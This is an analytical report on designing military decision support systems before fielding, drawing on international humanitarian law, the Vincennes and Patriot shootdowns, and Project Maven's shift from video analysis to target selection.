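# Designing military decision support systems before fielding: users, applications and legal duties

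## What these systems do and what must be settled before fielding

A military decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses data to inform or advise a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such software to manage supplies and maintenance, forecast conflicts and run war games. They also use it for targeting, the selection and attack of people and objects in war, where a wrong output can lead to civilian deaths. Older systems apply rules written by programmers. Newer ones (AI-DSS) rely on machine learning, which finds patterns in data, or on large language models, which produce text.

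In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the usual military reasoning that there is more data than people can make sense of, and that software that filters it frees them for harder thinking. They may also use the freed time to attack more often. Which happens depends largely on how a force staffs and paces its operations, and it can settle much of that before fielding the system, that is, before issuing it to units for operational use.

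International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgements. A badly planned system can leave them with that duty but without the time, information or power to fulfil it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most diplomatic debate about AI in war has concerned autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. At a 2023 panel in The Hague, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska called a system "decision-making" if it can connect its data processing to a weapon and so complete the process itself, according to the panel's written report, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). A decision support system (DSS) instead needs a person to turn its output into action.

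If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the same mistake by a decision support system (DSS) leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore largely limits that people set in advance, such as types of target, area and duration, and ways to intervene, such as a kill switch. With a DSS, much depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore a bad output.

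That may sound too reassuring. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, argues that people have underestimated these systems because errors look harmless as long as everyone presumes that a human will catch them.

The distinction between supporting and making decisions is also unclear in practice. The American Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Patriot seems to be a decision-making system in both modes under Klonowska's test, because the connection to the missile exists whether or not a person has to press a button. Blanchard and Bruun would look instead at how a force has configured the system, under which rules of engagement and under whose command. Klonowska's test is practical because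 a planner can apply it from a wiring diagram. But it misses the case that Blanchard and Bruun treat as the worst, in which an operator passively approves whatever a DSS recommends. Such a system works as an autonomous weapon even if it is not connected to a weapon.

### Describing a situation and suggesting an action

Blanchard and Bruun say a DSS can use data to describe (flag relevant information), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or recommend (nominate a target, propose a course of action). One product may do all three. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses nearly the same division. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who sat on the Hague panel, distinguished only between software that improves the picture of what is going on and software that suggests what to do about it. This coarser split is more useful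 for thinking about errors.

When a program only marks objects in satellite images, several people review its output before anyone fires. An analyst compares the image with other reports, someone else asks whether the object is worth attacking, and a commander weighs the attack. Any of them may notice that the program has mistaken a water tanker for a missile launcher. If the program instead recommends a strike on the supposed launcher, the recommendation still depends on that identification, as well as on assumptions about the object's importance and what a strike would achieve. But the person at the end receives a single proposal that combines all these steps, which shrinks what Pavlin calls the "human buffer".

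Suggestions are also harder to test. Pavlin said that object recognition works in many cases, though results can depend on the application. Good advice on actions requires an accurate model of the world and of the effects of each action. Showing that such advice is right in 99.9 per cent of cases would require testing the system in almost every possible situation.

Pavlin was giving a practitioner's judgement, without measurements. Software that only describes a scene can still hide things by filtering them out. An analyst can check a vehicle that the software has marked, but if it fails to mark the family sheltering next to it, she has no mark to check. Blanchard and Bruun make a related point about software that ranks targets, since the ranking influences which potential targets users see. The fact that a system only describes is therefore a weak reason to skip the questions below.

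People also make poor use of the chances they do have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence, as when a driver follows her satnav past a "road closed" sign. Bode reports that this tendency grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. Bode therefore doubts that a human approval step at the end of the process means much by itself, because rules that require one usually don't account for the person's needs, skills and weaknesses, or for how working with the machine will affect that person's behaviour.

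### Where the software enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks through a targeting cycle, which runs from setting objectives to assessing results. Doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense it into four phases, while Dorsey sets out the six of what militaries call the joint targeting cycle. Put together, their accounts (both from the first half of 2025) give roughly this picture:

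1. **Objectives.** Commanders define the goals of the operation. AI support at this stage was probably more an aspiration than a reality, in Blanchard and Bruun's judgement, though war-gaming software may influence the goals indirectly.
2. **Target development.** Staff identify, check and rank targets. Software can nominate people whose patterns of behaviour resemble those of other suspects, or set the order in which staff look at candidates.
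3. **Capabilities analysis.** Staff compare ways of striking a target. Software can help to estimate the civilian harm from each. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition.
4. **Force assignment.** The force commits aircraft, artillery or other means. Dorsey places the commander's judgement on civilian harm here.
5. **Mission execution.** Units find the target and attack it. Software can track the target, report its location or show which weapon is available. Autonomous weapons operate in this phase only.
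6. **Assessment.** Staff work out what the attack did. Software can help to estimate the damage.

Real operations do not simply run from phase 1 to phase 6; phases repeat, run backwards or overlap. Still, the order shows why examining only the final approval misses so much. By the time a commander considers an attack in phase 4, software may already have proposed the target, the munition and the expected number of civilian deaths. Dorsey warns that anchoring bias can then keep the commander's judgement too close to the first estimate from phase 3, even when later information supports a different one. This can happen even if the commander checks the estimate conscientiously.

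### The legal duties in an attack

The main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The table paraphrases the duties that bear most directly on a DSS, after the text in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

| Duty | In plain words | Article | Who bears it, on the text |
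|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct operations only against military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities | 48, 51, 52 | The parties to the conflict |
| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations | 57(1) | No specific person |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a lawful military objective | 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack |
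| Choice of means and methods | Take all feasible precautions to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack |
| Proportionality | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack |
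| Cancellation | Stop or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm excessive | 57(2)(b) | No specific person |

Article 57 also requires attackers to give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. ICRC lawyers match the whole article to Rules 15 to 21 of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the practice of states. The customary rules on conducting hostilities bind even countries that never joined the Protocol, and they apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Article 36 separately requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers have not settled how far that review covers decision support software.

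*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), which an ICRC legal adviser wrote in his own name, explains that "feasible" verification requires a force to use the most effective means reasonably available to it and to get more information when in doubt. The force does not have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment or be right every time, but an attack based on mere suspicion breaks the rule of distinction. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian (Article 50), and a house, school or place of worship whose use is in doubt counts as not in military use (Article 52). These presumptions are hard to apply to software that outputs a probability, because the Protocol does not specify whether a score of 80 per cent leaves "doubt". Someone therefore has to settle before fielding what a score means and what the user must do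 with a middling one.

The treaty does not say who must cancel an attack. Quéguiner reads that duty as applying at every level, down to the people who carry out the attack, because they may see what the planners could not. His example is an aircrew with orders to destroy a command centre who find that the building displays a protective emblem. They must suspend the attack, report what they see and ask for confirmation. Most planners rely on intelligence services, and he considers those services responsible for unreliable information, and planners and commanders responsible for negligent decisions based on good information. The duty of constant care also covers troop movements and manoeuvres before any attack, so a DSS that plans a route through a town could fall under it.

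States do not fully agree on who must take precautions. Some have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a given level of command. A speaker at a Sanremo round table rejected that limit as having no basis in the treaty, and said the duty falls on people with the authority and the practical capability to take precautions (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). That is a good working test for a DSS, because its design can remove a person's practical capability to take precautions without changing their authority.

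Proportionality is the legal duty that least resembles a calculation. Dorsey describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, in good faith and on the information available at the time. Some militaries set a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may not need higher approval. This ceiling can determine which level of command handles a case, but Dorsey fears that it comes to replace the proportionality judgement, and that software producing such figures quickly will make this worse. Blanchard and Bruun describe broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools to support these judgements and that such reliance has limits, though where those limits lie remains open.

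### Three questions to answer together

Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's legal division, spoke on a panel in The Hague on 15 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit, a conference on responsible military AI hosted by the Dutch government. He said that designers should keep in mind who will use the system, what it will be used for and which legal obligations apply in that context. He also warned against leaving everything to designers. He argued that design, development and use, taken as a whole, must not prevent people from engaging meaningfully in the decisions that the law requires of them. Otherwise the human becomes a "spectator" or "rubber stamp" in decisions that end someone's life. Woodcock summarised the session rather than transcribing it, so some of the wording may not be Davison's. The ICRC has since proposed measures for keeping legal decisions with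 people.

A military decision support system rarely has only one user, since an analyst, an operator, a legal adviser and a commander may all act on the same output. For each of them, a planner needs to know at least four things.

- *Role:* what this person does with the output, and who receives the result.
- *Training:* whether the person knows the system's limits well enough to question it. Davison made this depend on prior testing, since nobody can teach limits that nobody has looked for.
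- *Time:* Klonowska pointed out that a user with one hour interacts with a DSS quite differently from a user with five.
- *Authority:* whether the person can reject a recommendation, ask for more information or halt the attack.

Poor communication between two users can do as much damage as a weakness in one of them. If an analyst sees a low confidence score but passes on only the name of the target, the commander has no way of knowing that the score was low.

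Designers must also decide before fielding how the system will display its advice. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO, who studies how soldiers work with machines, contrasted two ways of giving advice. A system can show the single action with the highest probability, or it can show several actions with the arguments for and against each. The second makes it easier for the user to stay critical but takes longer to read. An explanation that users don't have time to finish is little better than none, and how long it can be depends on the user's time, which the designer does not control.

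The application comprises a task, a place and a tempo. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems tend to fail on tasks or in environments they were not designed for, so "finds vehicles in images" is too loose a specification. It also needs to cover the type of vehicle, the terrain and the number of civilians nearby. Accuracy figures need similar detail. Klonowska asked whether the system is being compared with a soldier with a gun or something else, and whether it performs as well in difficult military conditions. Even correct answers become outdated because the enemy adapts and the surroundings change. Pavlin said that engineers are trying to build in warnings for when a system may have become less reliable, and that users have to expect such moments.

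A faster decision cycle allows more attacks before better information arrives and leaves less time to discover mistakes. Advocates of military AI tend to present speed as an advantage for the force. Davison asked whether it also benefits civilians, and whether IHL in effect limits how fast a force may operate. The Protocol sets no specific time for verification. But if verification requires doing everything feasible, and a force has chosen a tempo at which hardly anything is feasible, it seems odd to let that choice excuse the missing check. The case is different for an emerging target that may vanish, where Quéguiner accepts faster procedures provided they leave room for practical precautions.

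The last question is which duty the output bears on, who holds that duty, and what information the holder needs. In Davison's examples, software may detect the shape of a tank or a person carrying a weapon. Whether a commander may lawfully attack that tank or person at that moment depends on behaviour, the presence of civilians and much else that the software does not detect. The output is a technical proxy for only one part of the legal judgement. Davison also called it unlawful to target men merely because they are of a certain age and carry weapons in a certain area. An algorithm that learns this rule repeats the violation every time it is used.

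A planner can go through the duties one at a time. For verification, the user needs the evidence behind an identification and a way to check it against an independent source. For proportionality, the commander needs to know who is likely to be near the target, what advantage the attack would bring, and how uncertain both estimates are. For cancellation, the crew needs a way to report what it sees to someone who can stop the strike. Van Diggelen would let software calculate values such as safety or mission effectiveness, but not weigh them against each other. This division is sensible, although Dorsey's point about anchoring suggests that a calculated figure already influences how people weigh them.

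The answers also depend on one another, which is the practical reason Davison insisted on considering them as a whole. A system might pass its tests with legal advisers who have an hour for each target, and a force might then use it in a campaign that allows them two minutes. The software and the advisers would be the same, but the advisers could do little more than watch, and inspecting the code would not reveal this. Van Diggelen noted that users are creative and that a designer cannot control what they do through design, so someone has to keep monitoring how the system is used. Klonowska described the stages as a loop, in which developers see how people interact with the system and then redesign it. She also wanted lawyers involved from the beginning, because early choices, such as how to define a target or which area to cover, constrain commanders' later legal decisions.

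## Aegis and Patriot, and the operators left out of their design

Armed forces misjudged the users and settings of their decision support systems long before they had machine learning. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner after misreading data from their new air defence system, Aegis, which was tracking the aircraft correctly. In 2003 American Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft because they trusted software that had misidentified them. In both cases the crews had a few minutes at most to identify an aircraft, using the information that engineers had decided years earlier to show them.

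### Iran Air 655

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and displays to track aircraft, help the crew classify them and pair weapons with targets. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes was using it in the Strait of Hormuz during a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled route to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Iranian fighters also used that airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

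Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor to 13,500 feet, at up to about 385 knots, and sending the identification code the airport tower had assigned. The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Some later remembered the aircraft at 6,000 to 8,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, but Aegis had recorded it above 12,000.

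The F-14 label came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. About three minutes into the flight, the sailor in charge of identification saw a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus never sent that code. The sailor had aimed the query at the airport, and its range setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens. One officer told the captain it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label. The regional command had also told crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until they learned otherwise.

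The altitude error had more to do with the displays. The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers sat before four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at individual consoles, which did not show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads, as Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software and military accidents. They did this just after the ship had turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks.

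One operator began calling out over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers, who had the authority to fire, depended on this spoken report because his own screen could not show the aircraft's altitude. He was also watching the boats. He had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes, and once the aircraft came within ten miles he had less than one minute to decide.

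A reused track number may also have confused the crew. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number and shares it with nearby ships. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that another ship, the USS Sides, had given it. Soon afterwards 4474 was reassigned to an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away, and the system did not alert the crew to the change. According to a reconstruction that Ding cites, crew members who asked about 4474 may have received data on that aircraft, which was coming in to land on a carrier. The official timeline gives this some support. An operator briefly selected 4474 when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two others remembered the supposed attacker at about 445 and 450 knots, well above the airliner's actual speed.

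### The setting Aegis suited

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that Aegis had performed as designed. He listed its strengths as long-range sensors, fast reactions and the ability to track many targets at once. Long range gives a crew time to gather data and think. Crowe wrote that these advantages can shrink severely near an airfield, which he attributed to geography rather than the system.

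This distinction is not much use to a planner, because geography is part of the application. The Vincennes's radar first picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, when it was almost over the runway and closing at five or six miles a minute. A longer-range radar could not have given Rogers an earlier warning. Crowe also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. In a strait with airliners overhead, the most important judgement was whether an aircraft was a fighter or an airliner, and the main screens of the people making it did not show one of the best clues.

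The tests had not covered this setting well. Ding describes an audit by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, whose staff did their interviews before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced them. They found that developers had tested Aegis at a site on land, without firing missiles. Test ranges were arranged so that attacks came from a predictable area, and crews could work out roughly when to expect them. In May 1988 the Vincennes's crew did practise against 17 attacking aircraft near a busy airfield in the Philippines, but they told friend from enemy mainly by a coded reply that friendly military aircraft send. Airliners do not send that reply, so the exercise can have taught the crew little about recognising one.

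Two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed on how much the altitude error mattered in the decision to fire on the airliner. General George Crist, who led U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought this unlikely. The first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Rogers also knew that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for him and had not answered repeated radio warnings. If Crowe was right, better screens might have prevented the misreading without preventing the shot. Crowe still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that engineers do more work on the displays in general.

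### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's land-based system against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding counts these three fratricides (attacks on one's own side) as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, counts 11 launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft. The counts probably differ because Patriot launched nothing in the F-16 case.

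A review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's IFF technology had performed poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the reviewers were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could also mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Nobody corrected that fault or told operators about it in training. The loss of the F/A-18 seems to have resulted from a less familiar fault, in which the pulses of neighboring Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could create false ballistic missile tracks.

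The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. With so little time and no independent source of information, an operator who doubted the software would have been risking the lives of his own unit.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, but automatic firing does not explain all of the incidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in some of them the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Breaking Defense adds that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. Requiring a human decision did not help because the person making it had little to go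 on besides the wrong classification.

Training made this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Blanchard and Bruun later raised a similar concern about operators who passively approve recommendations.

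### Two services, two roles for the operator

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis and Patriot because the systems have much in common. Both can identify, track and fire at a target without human input, though a person can still stop them. The Navy and the Army assigned different tasks to the people in that role.

| | Navy, with Aegis | Army, with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's usual role | Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even in an automated mode | Operators supervise a system that engages automatically by default |
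| Attitude taught | The equipment may be faulty, and responsibility lies with the crew | React quickly, engage early and trust the system |
| What went wrong | The crew misread accurate data | Crews accepted a wrong classification |

Software alone cannot explain the difference. A force can change how much people depend on a system through staffing, doctrine and training, without changing the code. The comparison also shows that giving people more of the work does not make them reliable at it.

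The Navy half of the comparison is less well supported. One of the documents that Kahn and colleagues use for the Navy's attitude is a training manual from 1991, three years after the accident, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes's crew had learned. They also describe the shootdown as a case of bias against the automation and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote that the sensors had given no clear indication that it was *not* an F-14. The crew did not simply distrust their equipment either, since they trusted the IFF console reading that produced the F-14 label but missed another output. That is a harder problem for a designer than teaching people to trust machines slightly more or less.

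### Ding's explanation

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that most accounts of such accidents begin too late, once a unit already has the system. He looks at how the military buys software. Traditionally it has used a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the product in that order. Operators get their say near the end. By then the basic concept is expensive and slow to change, so the force tends to field the system and leave the operators to cope. He describes three ways in which this leads to accidents:

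1. **Awkward interfaces.** Software can meet every written requirement and still be hard to use. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it, and fielded it.
2. **Weaknesses nobody has found.** Developers who do not know how soldiers will use a system cannot look for the faults that such use will expose.
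3. **Known faults that remain.** Operators or testers report a problem, but too late for an affordable redesign. Patriot's trouble with IFF is the obvious example.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a wrong assumption about how operators would use Patriot contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software had a timing error that made its tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Operators did, and Patriot missed an incoming Scud that hit the soldiers' barracks at Dhahran. Talking to a Patriot crew about their usual routine might have been enough to change the priority.

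Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps to show how much is settled early. In it, concept development accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions, which is not the same as a share of accidents or deaths. The figure comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, which he cites along with a book by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Aviation at the time was mostly hardware, and Ding argues that software differs from hardware in how it fails and how easily people can adapt it. The figure is good evidence that early choices matter, but a planner can't use it to estimate what proportion of failures in a modern targeting system are already determined by the time of the first test.

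The Aegis evidence is more specific and complicates the theory. Matt Jaffe worked as a systems engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind, and he pressed for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers had reasons to refuse. The display had little space, more symbols might overload the crew, and the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the requirements document and then attended one meeting of a few hours. He said its representatives were senior officers with no operational experience of such systems.

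Someone with an operator's knowledge did speak up in time, more than a decade before the Vincennes fired, but he lost the argument. The Navy was consulted, but that did not mean consulting the people who would use the system. Early feedback therefore isn't enough if the person giving it has no power over the requirements, or if the customer sends people who have never done the job.

### Complexity, crews and stress

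Ding tests his theory against two older ones. One of them, the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. The false missile tracks in the F/A-18 case fit this theory well, because they arose from an interaction between radars that was hard to foresee. The reassigned track number on the Vincennes might fit too, although engineers arguably should have foreseen the danger of reusing a number without warning. The theory is much worse at explaining accidents caused by known faults. At Dhahran, specialists already had the correction, so the accident was avoidable.

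According to the other theory, high reliability organisations, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers, manage dangerous technology safely through experience, constant learning and respect for the judgement of people on the front line. This explains some of what happened on the Vincennes. Rogers had moved a trusted air defence officer to the seat beside him, and the officer who took over the air defence console had not completed the formal qualification for it. In the last two minutes, this officer repeatedly pressed buttons that did not complete the firing sequence, while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. That may show poor training, a poor interface or, quite possibly, both. Better training would have done less to protect the Tornado, since even a very good Patriot crew would have had only a minute to decide and a wrong classification to work from.

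The third accident Ding examines shows more clearly how these theories overlap. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew was exhausted and poorly trained on the ship's navigation system. But the system's designers had also replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human factors specialists, and crews surveyed later overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls. The captain habitually used a backup mode, partly because he could not understand some automated functions. That mode removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. The crew's freedom to work around procedures therefore added to the danger, although high-reliability researchers usually regard such freedom as a source of safety.

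The Navy's account of the Vincennes put most weight on stress. When the crew's memories didn't match the tapes, Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that does not fit. Later analysts instead blamed information overload and clumsy displays. The displays explain why altitude was easy to get wrong, but they explain the speed error less well, because the large screens could show speed. Either a mix-up of track numbers or the crew's expectation of an attack would account for both errors.

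Stress and design are compatible explanations. People in combat are under stress, so a combat display that works only for calm users is designed for the wrong people. The Pentagon partly accepted this. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody faced discipline. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in Fogarty's report and none to RCA, and an inquiry that does not examine the contractor is unlikely to find fault with the requirements.

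### The Kabul airlift, and what four cases can support

Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when aircraft carried more than 120,000 people out of Afghanistan in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which works in short cycles of building, testing and talking to users. The 2,627 flights overloaded the tool, and it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the developers had made several fixes, trying out changes in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers relayed what the planners needed. Kessel Run had replaced a project that Lockheed Martin won in 2006, which still had little contact with users ten years after officials had set its requirements.

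The airlift shows that close contact with users can make repair very fast, but it is weaker evidence about accidents like the other three. Everybody notices when a program won't load, whereas the Vincennes crew reported no problem with the altitude display because they did not know they were misreading it. A scheduling failure might also have sent an aircraft off without refuelling support, which is serious but leaves more time to recover than a missile launch. Much of the praise comes from people who ran or worked on the project. Ding acknowledges that the case covers a single mission and that systems such as nuclear command and control may be unsuited to continuous changes.

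Scholars often use the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain accidents to illustrate the older theories, so Ding's argument is stronger for using the same accidents. But all four of his cases are American, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out. The larger problem is that he has no comparison cases. If the military built most of its software by the waterfall method, most accidents will involve waterfall software whether or not the method causes them. Aegis and Patriot have also been used successfully for decades. A fair test would need waterfall systems that worked well and iterative ones that failed, in similar operations. Ding suggests that such a comparison may become possible as the Navy moves Aegis to more continuous development. Until then, his cases make it very plausible that late feedback contributed to particular accidents, but they provide little evidence of how much earlier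 feedback would reduce the number of accidents.

In the current debate over AI, the American policy group ARI (2026) argues in *Hands on the Trigger* that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded, and it wants certification before the government awards a contract. Dhahran and the Vincennes support this concern, but "largely fixed" is too strong. Kessel Run's developers changed their software during an operation, and the Army and Navy used doctrine and training to give operators of similar machines very different roles. Certification before a contract could catch a missing altitude indicator if the reviewers include someone who has used the console in combat, but it would not account for a later decision to station the ship 47 miles from an international airport.

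## Project Maven, from video analysis to target selection

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, began in 2017 as software that marked objects in drone video. Its task has changed several times since then, and by 2026 American forces were using it to help choose targets in Iran. Aegis, by contrast, kept the same task when the Navy took it into a setting it suited poorly. Maven's history shows how a system can come to be used outside its intended application, the use for which a force specified, tested and approved it.

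### Marking objects in drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first wanted algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to add this software to existing systems in 90-day sprints and later bring similar tools to other areas of defense intelligence, but Work did not mention choosing targets.

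The intended users were overworked analysts. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, complained in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that they spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. When they saw something in a video, they usually typed it into a spreadsheet. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he planned to start with 38 classes of object and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

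At this stage, Project Maven's output affected how attack planners met their duty of verification only indirectly, through what analysts told them. A false mark delayed an analyst by a few seconds, because she was watching the same video and could see the mistake. This may be why military intelligence users strongly praised the system, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, even though the early models still made many mistakes.

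In the fiscal 2020 budget request, *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, officials still described Maven as a way to process drone video. But in October 2019 one of its detections contributed to an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), by the journalist Namir Shabibi, recounts the story, which Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* first revealed. During the American raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

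As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but object detection could not show who was inside. The software was still doing its original task, but a commander in the middle of a raid was now using its output to help make a decision, and had to verify the target under far more pressure than an analyst at a desk.

### From a shared map to recommended targets

Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen. Manson, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, compared it to Google Earth for war, with white dots on a map giving information on what is at each location and whether it is friend or foe.

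Users no longer had to combine these sources themselves, which made verification faster but also easier to get wrong. Two reports that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, and a user who sees a single dot may not know that both rest on the same blurry image. The friend-or-foe label also seems to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the law requires, although many of the people near a target may be neither friend nor foe.

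After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine the locations of Russian military equipment. Officials called these "points of interest" because supplying "targets" might have made the United States look like a direct participant in the war. In one case Manson describes, the Americans reported what they had identified as a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. Whichever term officials used, the coordinates would have been the same, and the Ukrainians still had to verify the target using whatever evidence the Americans had shared.

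The next function, recommending targets, has no clear starting date. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) attributes it to operators experimenting with a tool for analysing video. Manson said that by the Iran war of 2026, Maven was helping to identify and select targets and match them with weapons. This output bears on the precautions required in choosing weapons and targets, and on proportionality, since the choice of weapon largely determines the expected harm.

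Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much of the selecting people do depends on how much time they have. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that in the second Gulf War, 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan for about 1,000 targets, while in Iran one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 in two weeks. This is a supplier's promotional claim, and other people presumably reviewed the results. If it is literally true, that person had about five minutes per target, working twelve hours a day. The Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in the strike on a girls' school at Minab.

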